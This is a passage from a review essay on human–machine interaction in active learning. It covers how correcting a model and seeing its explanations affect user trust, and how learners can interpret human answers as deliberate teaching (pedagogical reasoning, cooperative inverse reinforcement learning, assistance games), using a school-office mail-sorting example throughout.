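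Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the text tasks gave a different result because they were more subjective. A face is either in the box or not, so fixing the box means correcting a faulty program's mistake. Choosing the five words that best identify a history passage is partly a matter of opinion, so editing the list may feel more like teaching the program your own view.

The text experiments partly test this, and the results don't support the subjectivity explanation. Each passage came from either a history book or a computing book, so the group that corrected only the subject was correcting objective errors, just like the people who fixed boxes. If objectivity were what mattered, this group should have trusted the program less than the group that gave no feedback, but their trust didn't differ significantly.

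Salience can explain this more easily. With only two subjects, correcting a wrong one takes little more effort than noticing it. Editing the list of words takes effort, but people can also do it when the program has chosen the right subject, so they don't spend that effort mainly on errors. On this reading, correcting lowers trust when it makes people dwell on mistakes, whether or not the mistakes are matters of opinion.

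That reading is also untested. The face and text tasks differed in length and material, and only the text task came with reasons for each prediction, as Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge. They never varied subjectivity within a single task, and finding no effect with text doesn't prove there was none. The two explanations lead to different predictions for the mailbox. If subjectivity is the explanation, correcting labels should lower the secretary's trust, because whether an email is a "complaint" or "other" is usually an objective matter. If salience is the explanation, correcting a label with a single keystroke should have little effect, and filling in a form that requires an explanation of every mistake should have more.

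### People choose algorithms they can adjust

Research on forecasting seems to show the opposite. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. According to Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, people willingly choose the algorithm at first but change their minds after seeing its errors in a practice round.

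Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, then looked for a way to reduce people's aversion to algorithms. In three studies, they paid people according to how accurate their forecasts were, and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could change its forecasts, and how much they could change them hardly mattered.

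Participants also did better when they could modify the algorithm, because this got them to use it at all. In the interview, the researchers say that people's adjustments tended to make the forecasts worse, and that tight limits kept the damage small. In active learning, by contrast, the corrections themselves are supposed to improve the model.

The forecasting studies and the face experiment can both be right, because they measured different things. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* measured reliance by recording what people chose to use, while the face experiment asked people how much they trusted a program they had no reason to use afterwards. The incentives also differed, since adjusting a forecast changed the number that determined a person's pay, while redrawing a box earned them nothing. Finally, adjusting a forecast was optional, but Honeycutt and colleagues required a correction for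 every error.

Trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. In *Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024), people explored a dataset with the help of a program's suggestions, and accepted more of them when the task was harder. According to Ottley's (2025) slides on the same study, people with the hard task relied too much on the suggestions, yet reported slightly less trust than people with the easy one.

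Being able to change a system's output may also help people judge the system accurately. *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction* (2023) reports two controlled studies of software that solves planning problems, such as routes for delivery vehicles. People who could modify the program's solution had better-calibrated trust, but watching its intermediate solutions could make people trust it too much.

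A likely reason is that modifying a route works as a test. If a user swaps two stops and the route gets longer, the program's version was better, and if it gets shorter, the program missed something. A user who draws a box around a missed face learns nothing new, because they already knew the program was wrong. This suggests letting the secretary try out a correction and see at once which other messages would change folders, so that they learn something about the program from correcting it.

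### When the learner really learns

None of the corrections in Iuzzolino and colleagues' or Honeycutt and colleagues' experiments changed the system. This was deliberate, since a system that improved might win trust by being better. But it meant that people could not see their answers take effect, which is supposed to make them willing to answer questions.

The improving program in the 2020 face experiment is the closest substitute, and it earned no extra trust. However, it improved on a fixed schedule, so its later successes did not depend on participants' corrections. If the secretary strikes out "Monday" and next Monday's messages all go to the right folder, the link between correction and improvement is much easier to see. A real learner can also disappoint people in ways the simulated ones couldn't, as when the secretary's first answer made the mailbox program misfile a complaint. A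 secretary who saw that might reasonably wonder whether answering was worth the trouble.

Uncertainty sampling may also hide the model's progress from the person whose corrections produced it. As the model improves, the program keeps selecting the cases it is least certain about, so the secretary may correct almost as many errors in the last round as in the first. The simulated systems couldn't reproduce this because they had no model whose weak points could shift.

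The participants were also unlike most annotators. They worked for between five and 25 minutes, on average, with a system they would never need again. A school secretary might spend weeks with the program and then depend on the folder it fills, so she would have more chances to notice real improvement and more reason to care about it.

None of these experiments varied both causes together. Everyone in the dog experiment could change labels during training, and no query rule chose the pictures in the face experiments. In an ordinary active learning project, the secretary sees mostly hard cases and also has to correct them, so the two effects might add up or overlap. Testing this would require a learner that really updates and four groups of users, one for each combination of query choice (by uncertainty or at random) and task (fixing each error or only marking it). Researchers could then compare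 each group's estimate of the program's accuracy on the whole pool with the true figure.

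## Do explanations shown with each question make trust more accurate?

A secretary who sees mostly hard cases can't judge the program well by counting its mistakes, but explanations could provide other evidence. If the program files a complaint correctly because of the word "refund", it will probably do so again next week, but if it relied on "Monday", it may not. To make trust more accurate, explanations must raise trust in a model that has learned the right rule and lower trust in one that hasn't. Experiments with real users support the second effect better than the first.

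### Watching a machine learn

Teso and Kersting gave a questionnaire to 17 undergraduates from an introductory course on deep learning. It described a machine that sorts 3 × 3 grids of black and white pixels, and gave the correct rule, which is that a grid is positive if both top corners are white. The students then looked at three learning sessions of five rounds each. The grids, the machine's predictions and the annotator's labels were identical in all three. The machine was wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two.

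The first session included no explanations. The second highlighted the two pixels that counted most, and from the fourth round on, these were the two top corners. In the third session, the highlighting never settled on the corners. The table gives the share of students who answered "yes" after each session.

| Question | No explanations | Explanations reach the rule | Explanations miss the rule |
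|---|---|---|---|
| Did it learn to classify images correctly? | 65% | 76% | 29% |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to check it on ten random images? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

The explanations moved students' beliefs in the right direction both times. They also changed what students thought of the machine's predictions, although the predictions stayed the same. The students' change of opinion was reasonable, because two right answers in a row could be luck, and a machine that relies on the wrong pixels will eventually fail.

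The percentages represent small numbers of students. Six thought the machine had learned the rule when they saw no explanations, and 11 thought so when the explanations were good. Even if nobody changed from "yes" to "no", a sign test gives p = 0.06 for that difference. The evidence for a difference between good and bad explanations, 11 students against two, is stronger, with p at most about 0.02 however the individual answers changed.

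The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Teso and Kersting think the students who saw bad explanations were so sure of their distrust that they felt no need for more tests. But a test on new images would show whether the distrust was deserved, so a bad explanation might also lead an office to give up on a program too early.

Because the students only watched, the study tests the effect of seeing explanations and not the full loop. They also knew the exact rule, so they could recognise a bad explanation at a glance. The study also assumes that an explanation shows what the model really used. Friedrich and colleagues found that a model could appear to have stopped relying on a shortcut under one explanation method but not under another. Such a misleading explanation would raise people's trust when their trust should fall.

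### An early model and a late one

*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) reports an experiment in which 36 people answered the learner's questions themselves, judging whether people's incomes were above a certain level. The program chose its questions by entropy. One group of 12 saw only the case to be labelled, another also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation. The researchers measured trust, on a scale up to 5, in a model at an early stage of learning and in one at a late stage. Each cell in the table gives average trust in the early model, then the late one.

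| Shown with each case | Trust | Workload | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 3, about 3 | 2.08, 2.25 | 4.23, 4.18 |
| Prediction | 3.83, 2.71 | 2.71, 2.67 | 3.69, 3.63 |
| Prediction and explanation | 2.42, 2.99 | 3.00, 3.14 | 3.31, 3.35 |

The late model deserved more trust than the early one, but only the group that saw explanations trusted it more. Trust fell sharply in the group that saw only predictions. The group that saw neither had little basis for judging the models, and its trust stayed near the middle of the scale.

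The groups differed mostly in how much they trusted the early model. For the late model, people who saw explanations reported about as much trust as people who saw nothing. So the explanations seem to have kept people from trusting a poor model too much, but they don't seem to have increased trust in a better one.

The fall in the prediction group may be a side effect of the query rule. The rule still picks the cases that are hardest for the late model, and by then these may be hard for anyone. People who only gave labels were right 66.7% of the time with the early model but 54.2% with the late one, and guessing would get about 50%. People who are this unsure of the answer will often disagree with the model, and may blame the model for it. An explanation at least gives them something they can see improve as the model learns.

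These results complicate Teso and Kersting's advice to turn on explanations only after some initial rounds. In the XAL experiment, the early explanations apparently helped people see that the model was still poor. An office that showed predictions from the start and added explanations later would begin with the arrangement in which people trusted the weakest model most. Asking only for labels during those first rounds would be safer.

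These results are averages from at most 12 people each. With groups that small, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The trust pattern therefore needs repeating with more people. The model improved about equally in all three groups, but explanations may still have made the labels somewhat more or less useful, by an amount too small for the experiment to detect.

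### Accepting the model's answer

Seeing an answer before giving your own tends to pull you towards it, an effect known as anchoring. In the XAL experiment, explanations helped people who knew the task well, but led people who didn't to accept wrong predictions. If an explanation highlights "refund" and "Monday", an experienced school secretary can tell that "Monday" is irrelevant, while a temp on their first day might assume that the school has some policy about Mondays.

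The 17 students in Teso and Kersting's study could not have shown anchoring, because they knew the rule and gave no labels. Anchoring matters a lot in real use, where the labels an annotator accepts become training data. If the mailbox program is right about 60% of the messages it asks about and the temp accepts every prediction, 40% of the new labels are wrong, and each confirms a mistake the model was already making.

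CINCER's check for suspicious labels won't catch these mistakes when they come in, because the suspicion is always zero when the person's label matches the model's.

One remedy is to ask for the label first and then reveal the prediction and the reasons, so that the secretary can still strike out "Monday". But Teso and Kersting hoped that explanations would improve people's answers by drawing attention to the parts of a query that matter, and an explanation shown after the answer can't do that. The lost help might outweigh the protection against being swayed if the person is an expert, but probably not if they are a temp.

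### The extra work

In the XAL study, people who only gave labels were on average the most satisfied and reported the least workload, while people who saw explanations were the least satisfied and reported the most. The researchers had expected explanations to make annotators more satisfied, but reading a reason and judging whether it makes sense takes more effort than choosing one of two labels.

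In the school office, explanations use some of the time the secretary has for answering questions. If the secretary has time to give 200 labels without explanations, they may manage only 150 with them, so the explanations would have to help at least as much as the other 50 labels would have.

### What people want to correct

In CAIPI, people can correct an explanation only by marking features as irrelevant. Teso and Kersting note that people could also correct whether a feature counts for or against a prediction, or how features rank against each other, but they didn't test these corrections.

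The participants who saw explanations in the XAL experiment complained about a wider range of things. The largest group of comments, 81, was about tuning weights, most often because a single feature counted for too much or too little. Another 28 were about removing a feature, reversing its direction or adding a new one, and CAIPI could use only some of those 28. Twelve compared or ranked features, and ten were about combinations of features.

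Suppose the program gives "late" the same weight as "refund". The secretary agrees that "late" is a sign of a complaint, but a weaker one, because plenty of absence notes mention lateness too. If the secretary strikes the word out, CAIPI pushes its weight towards zero; otherwise the weight stays too high. Adding fewer counterexamples might come closer to what the secretary meant, but somebody would have to decide how many would lower the weight by the right amount.

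The comments probably depend partly on how the explanations looked, since people who see a display that emphasises weights are more likely to comment on weights. What people do when a program actually accepts several kinds of correction is better evidence.

### A loop with real corrections

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presents such a program, EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages about hockey and baseball into two folders. Its classifier started with ten labelled messages, and another 1,185 were available to label. The 77 participants, who had little or no programming experience, had 30 minutes to make the classifier's predictions as accurate as possible.

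Forty participants used the full version, which showed the reasons for each prediction and a chart of all the words the classifier used. They could add words to the chart, remove them, or drag a word's bar up or down to change its importance. The predictions updated after each action, with arrows marking what had gone up or down, and users could undo any change to the words. The other 37 saw no explanations and could only label messages.

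On average, users of the full version added 34.5 words, adjusted the importance of words 18.3 times and removed 8.2 words. Removal, the kind of correction CAIPI relies on, made up only about 13% of their changes to words. EluciDebug's classifier began with ten words, which gave people a reason to add more, so the proportions would be different in a program that already used every word. But people were willing to tell the program what to look for as well as what to ignore.

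Classifiers built with the full version reached an average F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for labels alone, even though their users labelled an average of only 47 messages rather than 182. When Kulesza and colleagues later let the classifiers use every word in the labelled messages, labels alone did better, with 0.94 compared with 0.87 for the full version. Correcting words was more efficient per action, but a large number of quick labels produced better classifiers once those classifiers could make full use of them.

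Kulesza and colleagues tested whether people understood how the classifier made its decisions, which should support trust, but they did not measure trust itself. Participants predicted how a similar classifier would sort 12 short messages and explained why. Users of the full version scored 15.8 out of 24 for their reasons, 52% higher than the 10.4 scored by the others.

That figure overstates what people had learned, because users of the full version could see a chart of important words during the test and the others couldn't. Most of their advantage came from questions about words with no obvious link to the topic, on which they scored 6.8 out of 8 and the others scored 2.8. They could have found many of those words by reading the chart. The advantage is still useful, since a secretary could keep such a chart on the screen, but it doesn't show that half an hour with explanations leaves people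 with a better understanding once the explanations are gone.

Both groups did badly on questions about the effect of folder size. The classifier also favoured the folder with more messages, and the full version explained this beside every message a user opened. Users of that version averaged 1.8 out of 8 on these questions and the others averaged 0.6. Most people in both groups got none right, which suggests that users can miss an accurate explanation even when it is shown with every message.

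Unlike the XAL researchers, Kulesza and colleagues found no evidence that explanations increased the workload, probably because everyone worked for the same half hour. Users of the full version could spend that time on fewer messages, while the others had little to do except label, and one of them called it "a long 30 minutes."

EluciDebug comes closer to the full loop than Teso and Kersting's questionnaire, since people saw the model's reasons, corrected them and watched the model change. But it wasn't active learning, because people chose the messages themselves. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the tools for correcting words, because people were given both together.

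### Explanation and correction, separately

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, varied explanations and feedback independently. In each of two experiments, about 180 crowd workers imagined they were deciding whether to use a model to sort their boss's email into hockey and baseball. They reviewed its predictions for 20 messages, and half of them saw the model's three most influential words highlighted. Of all the workers, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the predicted sport, and a third named three words the model should use for each message. The model was about 76% accurate in the first experiment and about 94% accurate in the second.

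With the weak model, explanations lowered trust and being able to give feedback raised it. With the strong model, neither had a clear overall effect. As in the XAL study, explanations reduced trust in a poor model without increasing it in a good one. This evidence is much firmer than XAL's, because the first experiment compared 89 people who saw explanations with 89 who didn't, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The comparison between the weak and strong models is less direct, because they were tested in separate experiments with different people.

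It is unclear whether the lower trust was also more accurate. Explanations had no significant effect on how well people thought the weak model could tell the two sports apart, so they seem to have changed people's attitude to the model more than their estimate of its ability. Some of the lost trust may have been a reaction to the highlighting. The method highlighted the words whose probabilities differed most between the two sports, even when a word pointed to the sport the model had not predicted. This happened more often with the weak model and would have made its explanations look odd.

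It is also hard to judge whether the effect of feedback on trust was right or wrong. The model didn't change while people were using it, and Smith-Renner and colleagues had told them that it would learn from their feedback only afterwards. People who gave feedback therefore had to base any extra trust on what they expected of the updated model. That expectation turned out to be fair, because when the researchers applied each person's feedback to the weak model, its accuracy rose from 76.5% to an average of 83.6% with corrected labels and 86.2% with chosen words. These gains differed by less than 0.2 percentage points between people who had seen explanations and people who hadn't. This also agrees with the XAL experiment, where explanations didn't measurably improve the model.

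Many of the people who gave no feedback also expected improvement. About half of them thought the weak model would correctly classify a message it had already got wrong, although it had received nothing to learn from. Some believed that such programs get better with use. Explanations did not significantly change how much improvement people expected. Highlighted words don't show what makes a learner change, which people need to know to judge it accurately.

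With the strong model, people who had to name important words without seeing which words the model relied on trusted it less than people who gave no feedback and saw no explanations. CAIPI avoids this problem because its corrections always start from an explanation.

Honeycutt and colleagues found no significant effect on trust when they let people edit highlighted words in a similar task. Their result may differ from Smith-Renner and colleagues' because of when each study measured trust. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked about trust before participants could see whether their feedback had worked, while Honeycutt and colleagues' participants went through three rounds with a program that never learned. Giving feedback might raise trust because people expect the program to improve, and the effect might fade if it doesn't.

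### Explanations that people must learn to read

More recent work gives little reason to think that explanations alone make trust more accurate. In Ventura and colleagues' skin lesion study, people saw an explanation with every output, but their trust did not become more accurate.

Current language models can write out their reasoning step by step, which gives people much more to check than two or three highlighted words. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), 800 crowd workers read a model's reasoning about a moral scenario, then reported separately whether they had noticed an error in the reasoning, whether they agreed with the conclusion, and how much they trusted the response. Studies of active learning would benefit from measuring these separately too, because a secretary who agrees that a message is a complaint may approve the label without noticing that the model's reason for it is bad.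 Each worker saw only one scenario, so the experiment can't show whether people get better at judging a model as they keep working with it.

Experience with explanations may not be enough unless people also learn whether their own judgements were right. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), explanations didn't seem to help professional analysts. In interviews afterwards, the analysts said their normal work includes regular reviews of their performance and of particular cases they got wrong, which the experiment had left out. The researchers suggest giving analysts a period of practice and a review before measuring whether explanations help. The school office could similarly go back over a week's messages and show the secretary which ones the program had misfiled, next to the words it had highlighted. After a few of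 these reviews, the secretary would have some basis for deciding how much a highlighted "Monday" should reduce trust in the program.

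## Can the learner treat a person's answers as deliberate teaching?

The learners described so far assume that each answer is the person's best attempt at a correct label. When the secretary types "complaint", the program stores that label and refits, allowing at most for the chance that the label is a mistake. But people can also choose an answer for its effect on what the program does next. Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020), in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, give the example of someone who didn't enjoy a *Hobbit* film but clicks "like" to get more fantasy films. The recommender stores a false rating, which leads it to suggest the films the person wanted.

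In a stronger form of cooperation, the person would choose answers to teach the learner, and the learner would interpret them as deliberate teaching.

### Inferring a concept from a teacher's choice

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this kind of cooperation with two equations. A teacher has a concept h in mind and picks an example d to show a learner:

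P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) · P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′) · P(h′)

In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to give the right concept a high probability, and α controls how strongly. When α is 0, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the concept. As α grows, the teacher increasingly picks only the best ones. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1. The second equation is Bayes' rule, where P(h) is the concept's probability before the learner sees the example and the sum runs over all possible concepts. The learner favours concepts for which a teacher would probably have picked this example.

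Each equation depends on the other, so one way to solve them is to start with a simple learner and alternate between the equations. Suppose the mailbox program has to choose between two definitions of a complaint. The narrow one, {A}, includes only refund requests, while the broad one, {A, B}, also includes reports of broken equipment. Each definition starts with a probability of 0.5, and the secretary shows the program one complaint, a refund request.

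1. A learner that ignores how people choose examples stays at 0.5 for {A}, because a refund request fits both definitions. A report of broken equipment would have raised {A, B} to 1.
2. A teacher with {A} in mind has to show A. A teacher with {A, B} in mind can show A, which would leave that learner at 0.5 for the right concept, or B, which would take it to 1. Choosing in proportion to these values means showing A with probability 0.5/1.5, or 1/3.
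3. A teacher-aware learner that sees A therefore gives {A} a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75.

A helpful secretary using the broad definition would probably have shown broken equipment, so a refund request (A) is evidence for the narrow definition, {A}. But if the secretary picked a complaint at random, one using the broad definition would show A half the time. The right probability for {A} is then 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3, and the teacher-aware learner is overconfident.

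Repeating the reasoning makes the overconfidence worse:

| How the learner thinks the example was chosen | Chance of showing A under {A, B} | Probability of {A} after seeing A |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the concept | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| By a teacher, one round of reasoning | 1/3 | 0.75 |
| Two rounds | 1/5 | 0.83 |
| Three rounds | 1/7 | 0.88 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 |

With unlimited rounds, a teacher with {A, B} in mind always shows B, so a learner that sees A becomes certain that the teacher has {A} in mind. If the secretary is picking at random, a learner that sees A and concludes {A} is wrong one time in three.

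Shafto and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether people reason this way. In the first, 73 students played a game about rectangles. Eighteen began as teachers and clicked on two points to help someone else work out where a rectangle lay. After adjustment for area, 87% of the points they chose inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97% of those outside were close to its edge. Students who believed a teacher had picked the points also tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners, but students who had picked the points themselves, without knowing the answer, did not. People therefore seem to draw stronger conclusions from an example when they think somebody chose it to help them.

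Real teaching can be more complicated than the equations. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied people who taught regular expressions, patterns for matching text, by giving strings that did or didn't match. The helpful examples came in clusters and their order mattered, whereas standard learners usually treat examples as independent draws. For instance, a person might show a matching string and then change one character at a time, and a learner that shuffles the examples would lose the comparison between one string and the next.

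### Answers that steer the next question

In active learning, the program picks the example and the secretary controls only the answer. A truthful secretary has little choice about what to say, but an untruthful answer can sometimes teach the program more than a truthful one.

The program that counts negative words never asked about the polite complaints. It went wrong after the secretary truthfully labelled an absence note "other", which moved the threshold from 5 to 7. If the secretary had answered "complaint" instead, the threshold would have moved to 3, halfway between the routine notes at 1 and the absence note at 5, and the next question would have been about a polite complaint. An honest answer would then have moved the threshold to 2, where it would have stayed. The program would have misfiled only the ten absence notes, for an error rate of 1% instead of 10%.

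The false answer works because the secretary can predict how the program will react. It also does little harm, since even the best threshold misfiles the absence notes.

Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, treat answering as a planning problem. The learner picks each question, and the teacher, who knows the goal, picks the answer that should lead to the best later questions. In one simulation, a learner using uncertainty sampling received truthful answers to ten questions and failed to find a good decision boundary. A planning teacher made the learner more accurate on average by giving some false answers.

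They then built a learner that expects such planning. It assumes that the probability of an answer y is proportional to

exp(β · Q(y))

where Q(y) measures how well the answer would serve the teacher's goal, given how an ordinary learner would react to it. The number β measures how reliably the teacher picks the best answer. The learner then works backwards, giving more probability to goals that would have made the answer a good choice.

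Treating answers as deliberate teaching can make a single answer much more informative. Suppose a learner is looking for the better of two options and asks about the first. An ordinary learner takes a "yes" as one piece of evidence that the first option is good, and would have to ask about both several times to compare them. A teacher who is steering the learner says "yes" if the first option is the better one and "no" if it isn't, so a learner that knows this needs only one answer.

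In the main simulations, a search program looked for a target among 100 words by asking a simulated user about one word at a time. A user who planned just one question ahead got better results even with an ordinary learner, and better still with a learner that expected planning. But when the user answered without planning, the learner that expected planning did markedly worse than an ordinary one. Peltola and colleagues addressed this with a learner that mixed both models of the user and estimated from the answers how much weight to give each. With either kind of user, it did about as well as a learner with the right model.

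Ten university students and researchers then tried the search program with 20 target words. They answered yes or no to whether each word the program picked was relevant to the target. The words it picked were more relevant overall when it used the mixed model than when it took answers literally, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions.

This is encouraging evidence from real people, but it doesn't establish that they were planning. "Relevant" has no fixed standard, so some may have said "yes" to any word that seemed closer than the others, and the mixed model would also handle those answers better. The experiment with people also measured how well a search went, and didn't test whether a classifier works on a whole mailbox, which is what a school office needs.

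### People who steer an optimiser

Colella and colleagues directly measured how far people's answers departed from the truth. They showed 21 participants a curve and asked them to help a program find its highest point. The program had no access to the curve. It used Bayesian optimisation, which estimates the curve's height and the uncertainty of that estimate at every point, then queries points where the two combined are highest. Participants could reply with any height they liked.

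If the program has found a small peak but the highest one is elsewhere, truthful answers can keep it near the small peak for several questions. A false answer can make an unexplored region look more promising and send the program there.

Participants completed 10 tasks of 10 questions each, then 20 tasks of 5. As a baseline, the researchers ran the same program on the same curves with truthful answers. The score was the true height of the highest point the program had asked about so far, so participants couldn't raise it just by exaggerating. They scored significantly higher than the baseline, and their scores rose faster. Since only the answers differed, the improvement must have come from answers that weren't exactly true.

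The answers were on average about 20 points from the truth on a scale from 0 to 100, and answers moderately far from it seemed to work best. Two participants did worse than the baseline. One said they hadn't understood the task, and the other had given some random answers to see what the program would do. Participants who already knew the method didn't score significantly higher overall, though their scores improved somewhat faster.

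Most of the participants had technical backgrounds, and all of them could see the answer the program was looking for. A secretary doesn't know the best word weights for a classifier, so would find it much harder to steer one well. False answers also leave the program with a wrong estimate of the curve. That hardly matters if the only aim is to find the peak, but a mailbox program keeps every false label as training data.

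### A game in which only one player knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal account of two agents who share a goal that only one of them knows. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants by watching them, on the assumption that they act as well as they can for themselves. The cooperative version is a game between a human and a robot. In each round, both see the state of the world s, choose actions aᴴ and aᴿ, and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The parameter θ describes what the human wants. The human knows it, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected value of

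Σ γᵗ · R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

over all rounds t, where γ is a number from 0 to 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

A better-informed robot earns more reward for both itself and the human. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so designers don't have to add teaching or learning as separate goals.

Doing what an expert would do alone isn't always the best way to teach, as a small example shows. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more.

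- An expert acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour learns only that θ is below 0.5, so its best guess is 0.25. It makes 90 staples, and the total reward is 46.92.
- A human who makes one of each earns only 1. But the robot infers that the two items are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

The human gives up 0.02 to gain about four. In the best solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an expert acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to behave differently from what a standard learner assumes.

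They found the same pattern in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of rewards. A simulated expert went straight to the best place and stayed there, while a simulated teacher visited several good places. The robot inferred the rewards more accurately from the teacher's route.

### When asking is the best action

In such a game, a question is one possible action among others. The robot should ask when

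expected reward after hearing the answer − cost of asking and answering > expected reward of acting now

Suppose the robot in the paperclip example could ask for θ instead of watching the human work. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, without an answer it does best by making 50 of each item, for a reward of 50. If it knew θ, it could make 90 of the more valuable item whenever that was worth more than 50, which would raise the average reward to about 67.8. So the question is worth asking if asking it reduces the reward by less than about 17.8.

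Now suppose the robot already knows that θ is below 0.4. It should make 90 staples whatever the exact value, so the answer would be worth nothing. BALD would still count the answer as informative, because it would reduce uncertainty about θ. The two rules agree only when reducing uncertainty also changes what the robot should do.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied this rule to assistants based on language models. Their method, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's answer to a question under each, and estimates how much the answer would improve the assistant's next action. In a simulated household, the assistant had to prepare meals for users with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences and asked about a fifth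 as many questions as a model trained to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%.

The method also accounts for corrections, because acting may reveal as much as asking when the user can easily correct a wrong action. In a test on ambiguous questions, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct its answers, while the other methods needed more. In the school office, the learner would file a doubtful message and let the secretary drag it to another folder, provided the secretary is likely to notice a mistake.

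Language models simulated all the users in these experiments. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it may skip a question that is useful only in combination with a later one.

Solving the full game is much harder. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that earlier work had mostly handled around ten possible goals or fewer, and extends the approach to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play repeatedly and must learn to coordinate. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are already 10²⁰ pairs of strategies. The paper gives the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee. Their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would earn. The paper also proves that, under a standard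 assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

The guarantee holds only if the human also follows an algorithm, one that changes strategy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. People won't do this, so a practical assistant has to rely on a model of how they actually behave.

### What a wrong model of the person costs

Reading too much into people's choices can mislead the learner. Suppose the program highlights "refund", "Monday" and "canteen", and the secretary strikes out only "Monday". A teacher-aware learner might conclude that "canteen" matters, because a careful teacher would otherwise have struck it out. If the secretary was right to strike out "Monday" but stopped after that first bad word, the learner's conclusion about "canteen" is false.

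Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that it is safer to take people literally. A literal person acts only to do the task well, and a literal robot interprets every action that way. A teaching person also tries to inform the literal robot, and a teacher-aware robot expects this. Milli and Dragan compare the two possible mismatches:

1. A literal robot does at least as well with a teaching person as with a literal one, because the teaching is designed to help it.
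2. With a literal person, a literal robot does at least as well as any other robot, because its model of the person is right.
3. So a literal robot with a teaching person always does at least as well as a teacher-aware robot with a literal person.

Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 crowd workers moved through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or deduct points. Some workers earned points only for their own route, while others knew that a learner would see the route and that the learner's points would count too. They tested how well each robot could infer from the routes which colours were safe.

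Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did at least as well as the teacher-aware robot. The difference was not statistically significant, but the theory had predicted a clear advantage for the teacher-aware robot. One reason is that people varied, and the teaching model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. In simulations, this much variation reduced the teacher-aware robot's accuracy to 90% and barely affected the literal robot's. But at 90% the teacher-aware robot would still have beaten the literal one, so the participants must also have departed from the model in other ways.

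Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference. This conflicts with Peltola and colleagues, who had success with a mixed model. Their simulated users fitted one of the model's two parts exactly, which real people don't, but their ten human participants also did better with the mixed model. A yes-or-no answer also leaves less room for unexpected behaviour than a route through a grid.

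A model that predicts people better may not help either. Milli and Dragan give a small numerical example in which the model that better predicts what people do is worse at inferring what they want. The example depends on the learner treating two goals as equally likely when one is twice as common in the data. With the right starting probabilities, the better predictor would also infer better, but a real learner rarely knows them, so the problem can still arise. Sporring also cautions that predicting a teacher's responses is not evidence of better learning.

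### When a literal learner can't be corrected

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that taking people literally also has a drawback. In their example, a person and a robot build a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each will add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

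Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 20% for the wide shape. The person wants the wide shape and puts a block at the side. A literal robot assumes that someone who wanted the tall shape would have done the same half the time, so it raises the probability of the wide shape to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or a third. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot completes it by putting its block on top. If the person had started on top instead, the robot would have given the tall shape a probability of 100% and completed it at the side. The person gets the wrong shape either way, and Lazarski and Fisac show that this happens whenever the starting probability of the wide shape is below a third.

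A teacher-aware robot can avoid this. Someone who wants the tall shape can make that clear by putting a block on top, without losing anything, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape. The person can then get either shape, whatever the robot expected at first.

Both arguments are right about this example. If 20% of people really want the wide shape, the robots build the wrong shape this often:

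| Person | Literal robot | Teacher-aware robot |
|---|---|---|
| Acts only on the task | 20% | 40% |
| Also signals the goal | 20% | 0% |

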